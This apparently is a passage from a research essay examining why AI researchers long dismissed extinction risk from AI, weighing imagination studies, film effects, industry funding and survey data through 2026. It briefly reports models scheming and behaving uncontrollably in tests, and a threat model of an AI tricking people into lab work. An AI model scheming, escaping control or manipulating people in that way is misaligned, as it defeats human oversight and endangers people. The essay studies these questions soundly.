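Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) reviewed such work and concluded that merely specifying a future event makes people think it more likely. But Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012) argued in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* that the effect depends on how easily people can imagine the event. When they struggle to picture an illness, trying to do so can make it seem less likely. Similarly, in two experiments in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors took a murder defendant's claim of a coincidental DNA match more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would match.

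This may be how the absurdity heuristic works. Someone who tries to picture software killing everyone, and can't get past the first step, may take that failure as evidence that it couldn't happen. When Brooks asks what hands or tools a malevolent machine would use, he is partly complaining that the story is missing its middle steps.

If the absurdity explanation is right, repetition should also make a bizarre claim easier to accept, even without new evidence. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 Boston University students imagine 90 future encounters, each involving a random combination of a familiar person, place and object. On the final day, the students imagined half the encounters once and half four times, then rated the plausibility of each from 1 to 5. Unpleasant encounters averaged 2.27 after one attempt and 2.77 after four. Pleasant ones rose from 2.47 to 2.81, while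 the rise for neutral ones, from 2.66 to 2.79, could have been due to chance. Repetition alone therefore brought unpleasant encounters, which had started as the least plausible, about level with the others. However, the students had been told to imagine plausible events within the next five years, and the effect may not extend from everyday encounters to human extinction.

Lane et al. (2016) studied how children judge what is possible. Children of all ages said that impossible things cannot really happen, and older children were more willing to accept that improbable things can. The pattern was the same in children who first tried to imagine each phenomenon and in a control group of 39 who did not. Among those who tried, children who said they had succeeded were more likely to think the thing could happen, but they may have found it easier to imagine because they already believed it possible.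 These results are a reason not to assume that a vivid enough scenario would have overcome researchers' sense that AI catastrophe was absurd.

Some kinds of detail even make an outcome seem less likely. Across seven main experiments and six supplementary ones, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people lowered their estimate of an outcome when they learned the probabilities of the separate pathways leading to it. Each pathway is less probable than the outcome as a whole, and these smaller numbers seem to reduce people's overall estimate. If this applies to AI, Yudkowsky's reply to Shermer about the many routes to extinction could backfire, because a listener who hears "10 per cent" for each of seven routes may come away less worried than one who heard no numbers.

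These experiments support a general link between what people can picture and what they expect. They do not test the more damaging part of the absurdity explanation, that researchers rejected the risk before examining the argument for it, because the participants had no argument to examine. Researchers can also draw on years of watching systems fail, while students asked about an election have little to go on besides what they picture.

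### Films, belief and respectability

The imagination experiments strengthen an objection to the science-fiction explanation, which is that films should have made the danger seem more likely to researchers. The explanation could still hold if films made people believe more in the risk but also made it less respectable to talk about. A researcher could then put the chance of extinction at a few per cent in an anonymous questionnaire and still avoid the subject in a seminar. The conference surveys are compatible with this, but they included no questions about films.

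A study of a disaster film found a split between belief and concern, though in the other direction. *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) shows climate change plunging the northern hemisphere into an ice age within days. Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, questioned 301 cinemagoers in Norwich, England, immediately before and after they saw it. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. But respondents' average rating of how likely they were to experience climate change in their lifetimes fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. The abstract describes this as a fall in belief in extreme events, although the question was about climate change.

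Both changes were small, about a fifth and a seventh of a standard deviation. The study had no comparison group that watched a different film, so answering the same questions twice may have contributed. Concern also rose about radioactive waste and the loss of species, which the film was not about, so the result looks more like a change of mood than a reassessment of climate change. But only 5 per cent of the audience had come because they were interested in climate or environmental films, so the film had not simply attracted people who were already worried.

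Eleven of the viewers joined discussion groups a month later, and most thought the events in the film could not happen. One objected that the world can't freeze in a day. Another said the film would have had more impact if viewers had known where "the truth ended and Hollywood started". According to the science-fiction explanation, researchers reacted the same way, rejecting an exaggerated version of a danger and then discounting the real one too. Yet the cinemagoers who became less convinced also became, on average, more concerned. To dismiss AI risk, researchers would have had to become less concerned as well as less convinced, or stay convinced and hide it.

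The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran an experiment on a subject closer to AI, whether to ban weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Campaigners for a ban call the weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public. In an article for Good Authority, Young and Carpenter describe surveying a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to test whether the term "killer robots" changed attitudes. They also varied the order of the questions. Half the sample was asked first about the science-fiction films and series they had seen, and then about the weapons. The other half was asked about the weapons first, so that they would not have films in mind when they gave their opinions.

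Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and their opposition was stronger when the film questions came first. Since people choose what they watch, the link with viewing may reflect the sort of person who enjoys such films. The experimenters controlled the order of the questions, so the effect of order is better evidence of cause, but it appeared only among the keenest viewers. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

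In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported that Americans' support for autonomous weapons rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary. Inattention to the questions is therefore unlikely to explain why the term "killer robots" had no effect.

A passing reference to the Terminator should have made little difference to researchers if they resemble the general public, and should have made them more worried if they resemble the fans. Neither fits the explanation that films caused researchers to dismiss the risk. But Young and Carpenter measured support for a weapon, and a person can oppose a weapon without thinking that machines will escape control. They also did not ask whether the risk deserved serious study, so their results would not show whether films damaged its respectability.

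More recent work has not filled that gap. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of material and answered again. Four packets varied the type of AI system and whether the text described it in human terms. A fifth contained articles about severe, large-scale risks, included to check whether a single reading session could change views. Describing a program as if it were a person is one feature of robot fiction, but to isolate the effect of fiction, an experimenter would have to give two groups the same argument for the risk and mention a film to only one.

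There is informed opinion about respectability itself, but no experiment. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) advocate experiments that place people in simulated futures to see how they would respond to technologies that do not exist yet. They think other experimental scientists have neglected such work because of serious threats to its validity. People in a simulation may not behave as they would if the technology were real. This sensible worry is closer to the empirical-culture explanation than to embarrassment about films. They also put "science fiction" in the name of their own method, so at least some established scientists don't consider the association disqualifying.

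### Sponsors and conclusions

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on whether funding affects what researchers conclude. Cochrane's systematic review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely to reach a conclusion that favoured the sponsor's product (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51), though the reviewers rated this evidence as low quality. Sponsored studies were also 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked, which the reviewers rated as moderate-quality evidence.

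A company may sponsor trials mainly of products it already expects to succeed, which would produce some of this difference without biasing anyone. That can't easily explain the review's finding, from six papers, that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often than those of other studies did. By most of the usual checks, the sponsored studies were no worse designed, and they more often met the standard for blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment.

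*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal experiments on cholesterol-lowering drugs, separates results from conclusions more clearly. It found that the independent experiments showed larger benefits, yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions in the drug's favour, compared with 21 of 28 others. The samples are small, and the difference could just about be due to chance. If the difference is real, the sponsors influenced how researchers interpreted their data. Opinions about AI catastrophe should be more exposed to that kind of influence than drug trials are, because they consist almost entirely of interpretation.

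More recent trials show a similar pattern. According to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92 per cent of the trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor, compared with 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. The paper reports this 12-point difference as an odds ratio of 2.9, which makes it sound larger than it is.

None of these comparisons assigned researchers to a sponsor at random, but an experiment on expert witnesses came closer. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, the experimenters paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files. They deceived some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. On two standard instruments for scoring risk, the supposed prosecution experts tended to give higher scores than the supposed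 defence experts. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a gap that size would put the average prosecution expert's score above about 80 per cent of the defence experts' scores for the same offender.

This is the best evidence here that a client with a stake in the answer can change what trained professionals conclude, and it involved judgments of danger. But both sides paid their experts, so the cause may have been loyalty to the side that hired them rather than money. The experts also knew which answer their client wanted in the case. By contrast, a company that gives a professor a grant for image recognition has not asked her about extinction, and she may never connect the grant with that question.

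Many machine-learning researchers receive industry money that could bias them. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, checked the published CVs of tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They recorded awards and grants from 14 companies they classed as "Big Tech", and then any financial tie at all, including a doctoral fellowship or an internship. The percentages below exclude people whose funding they could not determine.

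| Computer science faculty | Direct funding from Big Tech | Any financial tie, past or present |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 52 per cent figure leaves out 118 of the 267 faculty members, whose direct funding was unknown. If none of them had received any, it would fall to 29 per cent. The count of ties among AI faculty is also doubtful, because the numbers printed for the four universities do not add up to the total. Abdalla and Abdalla warn that four elite departments cannot represent all academics, and say they cannot prove any intention to influence research.

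Abdalla and Abdalla also did not compare the opinions of funded and unfunded professors, so their study shows that professors were exposed to a possible bias, not that it affected their opinions. The bottom row of the table suggests that researchers with company ties can still write about AI's harms, since the ethics authors had at least as many ties to the companies as their colleagues did. Abdalla and Abdalla would answer that the money shaped what those authors wrote and favoured problems with technical solutions. But the companies that pay for AI research do not all want the same thing said about its dangers, whereas the sponsor of a drug trial has an obvious preferred answer. Abdalla and Abdalla's list of companies includes OpenAI, for example, which was publicly cautious about GPT-2.

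Their comparison with the tobacco industry suggests another way that funding could lead to dismissal. The industry's research council paid for good work on the basic biology of cancer, which drew scientists away from the effects of smoking without requiring anyone to change a conclusion. Similarly, a researcher with generous funding for computer vision might never consider the question of catastrophe, and would tell Krueger at a conference that he mostly thought about his own area. A government grant for computer vision would have the same effect, so this explanation doesn't depend on the funder having anything to hide.

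Google has put more direct pressure on what its employees say. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which the company told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and had them consult policy and public-relations staff before publishing on certain topics. This is evidence for the version of the incentive explanation in which people keep their beliefs but change what they say. It applies more to employees and their academic co-authors than to the independent professors who also dismissed the risk.

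No published experiment appears to have tested the absurdity, fiction or funding mechanism on machine-learning researchers. Field's reading trial had suitable participants, but it did not vary whether an argument sounded like fiction or who had paid for it. An experimenter could test the fiction mechanism directly, at little cost, by sending reviewers at a machine-learning conference the same short paper on loss of control, with a film reference in half the copies. The reviewers would rate how likely the danger is and whether the paper deserves a place on the programme. If the reference made them less willing to accept the paper but did not change their estimates of the danger, fiction would have damaged the subject's respectability without changing what researchers believed.

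## How opinion moved after 2023 and what that implies

Events after November 2022 changed most of the conditions that the explanations depend on. ChatGPT and its successors showed researchers what language models could do. Bengio and Hinton, two of the field's eminent researchers, voiced the worry themselves. Newspapers repeated the claim about extinction until it was no longer novel, the companies building the models attracted enormous investment, and governments began to discuss regulation. Each explanation predicts that opinion would respond to at least one of these changes. Because the changes overlapped, a rise in concern alone can't show which of them caused it. The order in which opinions moved is more informative, and so is any difference between what researchers said in public and what they said in surveys.

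### Two survey rounds after ChatGPT

The AI Impacts surveys give the best comparison, because the 2022 round closed a few months before ChatGPT appeared. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the next round, from October 2023. Researchers answered another round in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figures here for the 2024 round come from a detailed account by Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site.

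The last two columns of the table both show answers to the question of how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. For 2023, Kestin and Soares report the median and mean of 1,321 answers.

| Round | Authors surveyed | Replies analysed | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI by | Median risk | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
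| 2016 | 2 conferences | 352 | 21% | 2061 | – | – |
| 2022 | 2 conferences | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 5% | – |
| 2023 | 6 venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2024 | 6 venues | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% | 18.3% |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by two years between 2016 and 2022, then by twelve years in little more than a year. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues give the second shift as thirteen years in the journal version of the 2023 paper. That puts the 2022 forecast at 2060 instead of the 2059 reported in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), a difference too small to matter.

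AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that its questions were nearly identical to those of 2022, so a change of wording can't explain the jump. The sample did change, because AI Impacts contacted only NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2022 and added four other venues in 2023. Authors at the added venues may always have expected HLMI sooner. Comparing only NeurIPS and ICML authors across the rounds would remove that difference. But the number of venues stayed at six in 2024, and the forecast date for HLMI still moved five years closer.

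The dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked in 2024 when it would be possible to automate every occupation, and the forecast was 2098. That is 56 years later than the forecast for HLMI, even though a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. The direction in which the HLMI forecasts moved is therefore more trustworthy than any of the dates.

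### How much the risk estimates moved

The rise in the median from 5 to 10 per cent exaggerates the change in opinion. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median tends to jump between 5 and 10. Across three pooled versions of the question in the 2024 survey, 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10 per cent, just enough to put the median there. In 2023 the share was between a third and a half, depending on the question, according to AI Impacts. Its FAQ notes that one of the four questions about extinction or a similar outcome already had a median of 10 per cent that year. The mean on the general question rose by only about an eighth.

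Researchers also continued to disagree. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that the median answer in 2024, two years after ChatGPT, was 10 per cent, but about a quarter of respondents still put the risk at 1 per cent or less and another quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. He concluded that the field can't agree on anything.

Part of the rise may come from who replied. After Grace (2024) summarised the 2023 results for a forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter objected that unconcerned researchers may not have opened the survey. Sandkühler and colleagues had checked for participation bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. But such a check compares researchers by characteristics known in advance, which don't include how worried they are.

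The response rate then fell by a third. Suppose that 45 per cent of respondents in 2023 gave 10 per cent or more, a figure within the range that AI Impacts reported. Of every 100 people invited that year, 15 replied, about 7 from this more worried group and 8 from the rest. Of every 100 invited in 2024, 10 replied, about 5 from each group. Even if nobody had changed their mind, the 2024 result would have followed if replies fell by roughly a quarter among the more worried and two-fifths among the others. A modest difference in people's willingness to fill in a long form could therefore look like a change of opinion, though this calculation doesn't show that it did.

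Portfolio reports that the series also probably under-represents researchers at the companies building the most advanced models, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. This could bias the figures in either direction. The last round closed in December 2024, so the series can't show how researchers reacted to events in 2025 or 2026.

### What people in the field said publicly

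Public speech changed far more visibly. When the AAAI panel met in 2009, its chairs wanted to tell the public why scientists were comfortable. In May 2023, Bengio, Hinton and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

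The momentum did not last. Lovely's *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a Slovenian translation of his MIT Technology Review article, says that talk of an AI bubble and OpenAI's GPT-5, a heavily promoted model that disappointed many users, put the people who warn of catastrophe on the defensive. White House advisers took this as proof that the warnings had been wrong. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, likewise says that the "doomers" had seemed to be losing the argument for most of two years, until the summer of 2026.

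That summer, the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents gave researchers new evidence. Anthropic, Meta and Google also acknowledged uncontrolled behaviour by their models during tests, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026). In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of them co-founders, signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". The letter urged the US government to coordinate a global slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*

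On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes his thread, where he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. He also said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he hears the same people express fear in private.

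Several colleagues backed him within days. Paul Christiano, a long-standing figure in AI safety research, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes probability estimates from Max Tegmark and from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. Hinton gave his estimate to the BBC. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some higher estimates. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises others from filmed interviews published by the non-profit Palisade Research.

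| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10%, as "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills everyone within a decade |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Extinction within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction, no period given |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, no period given |
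| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, as reported | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Max Tegmark, MIT | Well above 50% | Loss of control within a few decades, in an unrestrained race |

These numbers are answers to different questions, and Hinton said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. The people who gave them are also a selected group. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, acknowledged that those who agreed tended to have something to say, and included more members of safety teams than a representative sample would have. Palisade had released 12 of the 22 interviews when SMARTmania reported on the series.

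*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has a broader range of authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Hinton and Bengio. InfoCom reports that the company staff signed in a personal capacity and that the paper mentions human extinction as an extreme outcome of losing control. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta declined to comment on the paper.

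### What researchers worry about most

Existential risk appears much less prominent in surveys that ask researchers to name their greatest worry. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Ananya Karanam, who read and sorted most of the answers by hand, reported in 2025 that about 3 per cent named existential risk, which did not reach the top ten. Malicious use came first at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

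Another 4 per cent named alignment or control, and 1 per cent disempowerment. If no answer was counted twice, about 8 per cent of respondents were most worried about something close to AI catastrophe risk. Karanam took the results as a corrective to media hype about extinction, and they do suggest that researchers are not preoccupied with it. But the question covered only each respondent's greatest worry, and someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in twenty years may still worry more about deepfakes already in circulation.

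In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, just over half of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 per cent chance. Yet 83 per cent said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46 per cent said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Researchers in 2016 had mostly accepted Russell's problem but ranked other work above it. That ordering seems to have persisted after ChatGPT's release, at least until the end of 2024.

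The UCL survey can't show whether worry about existential risk rose or fell, because it has no earlier round for comparison. Researchers did not become pessimistic overall. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of American adults.

Only one poll in this set is recent enough to reflect the incidents of 2026, and it is weak. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 39 per cent wanted to slow the development of frontier systems and another 16 per cent wanted a temporary halt. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which appears to describe the same poll, interprets this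 as a sign that unease had spread beyond safety campaigners.

In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, by comparison, 34 per cent said slower global progress would make them most optimistic, and the same share chose faster progress. The incidents do not necessarily explain the difference, because the questions differ and, even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 people at random, chance alone could shift such a figure by nearly ten points in either direction. Its respondents, too, most often named human misuse as the greatest danger of the next ten years (38 per cent), followed by misaligned AI (20 per cent). That 20 per cent is several times what the UCL team found, probably because Cybernews offered a list of answers and the UCL team had respondents write their own.

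### Forecasts moved before risk estimates

If researchers had dismissed the risk because they thought human-level AI was distant, their concern should have risen after their forecasts shortened. The AI Impacts surveys roughly fit this pattern. By October 2023, researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence had moved twelve years earlier, but their median estimate of the risk was still 5 per cent, and it rose only in the next survey. Since it takes little to move that median, the lag could be due to rounding.

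A stable risk estimate is compatible with the long-timelines account. The question about extinction has no deadline, so a researcher who always expected HLMI to arrive eventually can give the same answer whether she expects it in 2059 or 2042. But the problem looks more urgent if she expects it sooner. Someone who was 35 in 2023 would be 71 and retired in 2059, but only 59 in 2047 and 54 in 2042. With the earlier dates, Ng's argument for waiting would lose most of its force for her, even if she thought the machines would be no more dangerous than before.

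This fits Bengio, who shortened his forecast before he acted, but the survey series can't show that his case was typical. Each round reached mostly different people, so nobody knows whether the researchers who shortened their forecasts were the same ones who became more worried. Surveying the 2022 respondents again would answer that question.

One change of opinion came too early for the account to explain. The share of researchers who wanted AI safety to have higher priority grew from just under half in 2016 to 69 per cent in 2022. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that it was already 68 per cent in the 2019 survey, which described safety somewhat differently. AI Impacts found 72 per cent in 2024. Nearly all of the rise took place while the forecast date for HLMI hardly moved, and the share rose little after the date jumped twelve years in 2023. Safety research was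 becoming an ordinary academic subject in those years, with its own papers and doctoral students, and this may have mattered more than the forecasts. The measure is crude, though, since people can want more safety research without fearing a catastrophe.

Expectations of progress rose outside the field as well. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when an AI model would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had expected less progress than the experts. Researchers' professional motives can't explain this reversal among superforecasters, who are generalists, but a response to new evidence can. Researchers' own forecasts plausibly shortened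 for the same reason.

### Speech moved more than anonymous estimates

If concern for career standing explains the dismissal, researchers should sound calmer in public than in private, and their public speech should change quickly once it is safe to speak. Between 2016 and 2023 the typical anonymous estimate hardly changed. The median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 per cent in Grace and colleagues' first survey, and a closely related question about extinction had the same median in October 2023. Public discussion changed much more over the same period. Bengio remembered extinction as having been "not a subject" among his colleagues, but by the end of the period hundreds of people had signed a public statement about it.

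That contrast is some of the best evidence for the career-standing explanation, because one can accept it without deciding whether the researchers were right. A person who put the risk at 5 per cent in 2016 could have said so then. If most of the field had kept quiet for fear of looking foolish, a statement signed by a few eminent people would have led others to voice opinions they already held.

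Two other explanations fit the numbers equally well. One is that researchers saw no reason to speak about a 5 per cent risk when they expected it in the 2060s, but some reason once they expected it in the 2040s. The other is that journalists began asking. Researchers who said nothing about extinction in 2016 because no reporter had asked them were not hiding their opinions. The people who signed statements are also a small fraction of those who publish, and the two best-known signatories say that their beliefs changed, not just their willingness to express them.

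Coxon's claim is more direct evidence of a gap between public and private speech, but only at the top of two companies. He worked at both and could have heard such conversations, but he was also resigning in protest, and his case is stronger if executives secretly agree with him. His own account is more mixed than the sentence the press repeated. IBTimes Australia quotes his view that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand them and are locked in a race. If he is right about OpenAI, many of the staff there who sound calm really are calm.

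The reaction to his thread looks like the cascade that the explanation predicts, with one person speaking and others quickly following. It would be stronger evidence if those others had previously kept their doubts to themselves. But Hubinger works on misaligned AI and Christiano had been writing about the problem for a decade, so colleagues already expected both to voice concern. The explanation is mainly about people who would surprise their colleagues by admitting concern, such as a computer-vision specialist in a department where nobody mentions the topic.

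By September 2026, the risk estimates researchers gave under their own names were at least as high as the anonymous ones. Hinton's estimate of 10 per cent covers ten years, whereas the survey's median of 10 per cent has no time limit. Fear of sounding alarmist can't still have been holding back the researchers who gave these named estimates, but we can't infer the same about researchers who are not in the news. A repeat of the 2022 NLP survey, in which researchers guessed their colleagues' opinions, would show whether they still misjudge one another.

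### Staff with more to lose

If financial interest had caused the dismissal, the dismissal should have grown stronger as the stakes rose, especially at the companies with most to lose from regulation. That prediction clearly failed. While the industry was, by Lovely's account, spending the equivalent of several Manhattan Projects on data centres, people who worked in it signed a letter asking the government to slow it down. The UCL survey also counts against the financial explanation, since the share most worried about existential risk was about the same in industry as in universities. Both shares were near 3 per cent, however, so a difference would be hard to detect.

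The Los Angeles Times notes that some cynics think leading companies welcome warnings because regulation would keep out competitors. If so, financial interest could lead people to raise the alarm as easily as to dismiss it, and we couldn't predict which without specifying who would profit from which policy. People may also choose employers who share their existing views. Some of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about this risk, so a worried employee there may have been worried before she had any shares. Her case shows that money doesn't always keep people quiet, but it is little evidence about a researcher who joined a company without an opinion and then had a financial reason not to form one.

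A weaker version of the explanation, that money affects what researchers say but not what they believe, fits the evidence better. Coxon spoke out as he resigned, and Hinton had done so as he left Google. The employees who signed the paper on an intelligence explosion did so as individuals, and three of the companies would not comment. But Hubinger and Nanda gave their estimates while still employed, and Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, left the industry and remains unconvinced.

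The interviews slightly support the self-image explanation. Asked why he stays, Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. As the explanation predicts, he accepts that the danger is real and sees himself as part of the remedy. Safety teams give researchers a way to do this that hardly existed in 2014. But someone who sincerely believed his work reduced the risk would give the same answer, so we can't tell from his answer whether the belief or the self-image came first. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told her interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because the lab pays her.

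### Demonstrations and arguments

The machines changed between Russell's 2014 essay and the 2023 statement, but the arguments for the risk changed little. This supports the view that researchers discount reasoning about systems that don't exist, and it counts against unfamiliarity as a sufficient explanation. By October 2023, few people in the field can have been unaware that Hinton and Bengio feared extinction, yet the median anonymous estimate had not moved. However, press coverage conveyed the conclusion far more than the reasoning, so many researchers may still not have encountered the arguments.

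The same result is some evidence against three other explanations. By the autumn of 2023, a respected insider was giving the warning instead of outsiders, repetition had made the claim less strange, and anyone who had been afraid to worry was no longer alone. If distrust of outsiders, the strangeness of the claim or fear of worrying alone had kept private estimates low, the estimates should have risen by then, unless the effect was slow or the rounding of answers hid it.

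ChatGPT demonstrated ability, but nobody lost control of it, so in 2022 it did not give experimentalists the evidence of danger they had asked for. The early sequence of events therefore can't show whether researchers had dismissed the risk because they wanted experiments or because they expected long timelines, since a fluent chatbot both shortens forecasts and gives people something to test. Demonstrations of misbehaviour are a cleaner test. Insider.gr notes that models had already shown a tendency to scheme while the doomers seemed to be losing the argument, so laboratory results of that kind did not change the public mood, though the break-in at Hugging Face, which had a real victim, apparently did.

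Whether it changed researchers' minds is still unknown, and some clearly wanted more. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, published the week after Coxon resigned, quotes two of them. Khlaaf said that scientific claims "require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Eric Xing, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubted that an AI system could produce a lethal virus. He said that assembling one depends on the sequence, the temperature and the order of the parts, and that the whole collapses if one piece is out of place. Designing drugs would be easy, he said, if this were not so.

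Xing's objection is specific and comes from someone with relevant expertise. It resembles Brooks's 2014 question about what hands a malevolent machine would use. A decade of progress in software had not answered the objection, because breaking into a company's servers is no evidence that a system can grow a virus. Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, replied in the same article that a clever enough system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work, but this is again an argument about a machine that doesn't exist yet. The evidence from 2026 therefore unexpectedly supports the empirical-culture explanation, because it correctly predicts what the remaining sceptics ask for. But bias isn't needed to explain Khlaaf's demand, since anyone who thinks theories should make testable predictions would demand the same of a cosmologist.

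### Films and hype

Some researchers still referred to films. In the UCL survey, a respondent whose main fear was malicious use was not worried about a "HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario". Another, who named hype as a concern, complained that people either overhype AI or see it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Both brought up fiction unprompted, as the science-fiction explanation predicts. But Karanam quoted them as illustrations, so their answers don't show how common the association was. Nor do they show whether films led these researchers to dismiss the risk or whether they only used films to describe a view they held for other reasons.

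The second comment is equally an example of the backlash against present-day hype. That version of the explanation predicts more dismissal as publicity grows, and few technologies can have had more publicity than AI after 2022. About 5 per cent of the UCL respondents named hype as their greatest worry, more than named existential risk. Irritation with hype evidently exists, and Lovely's account suggests that it spread when GPT-5 fell short of its advertising. But if it strongly influenced what the field believes, it should have lowered anonymous estimates of the risk after ChatGPT, and it did not do so in either round.

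The older version, in which memories of failed promises made researchers avoid the subject, predicts that a long run of success would bring them back to it. Eric Horvitz's signing of the 2026 paper fits that prediction well. In 2009 he was one of the two chairs who reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, and in 2016 half of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues still thought the argument for one was probably wrong. Seventeen years after Asilomar, he signed a paper about what would happen if an intelligence explosion began. Signing it doesn't commit him to thinking the result would be catastrophe. And an AI scientist who had never thought about the AI winters, but had sincerely expected progress to be slow, would have had the same reason to sign.

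## Was there an error, and do the same explanations apply to those who worry?

Horvitz's change of mind about an intelligence explosion does not settle whether his 2009 panel was wrong about the danger. Some prominent computer scientists still consider the danger unproven or negligible, and if they are right, there is no error to explain. Others accept that the risk is real but argue that dismissing it was reasonable given the evidence at the time. Critics have also applied the explanations for dismissal to those who warn of catastrophe, since funding, reading and temperament may have shaped their beliefs too.

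### AI as a normal technology

In 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed case against the risk claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a rival species. They argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. Their view combines a description of current AI, a forecast and a recommendation, so evidence for one part need not support the others.

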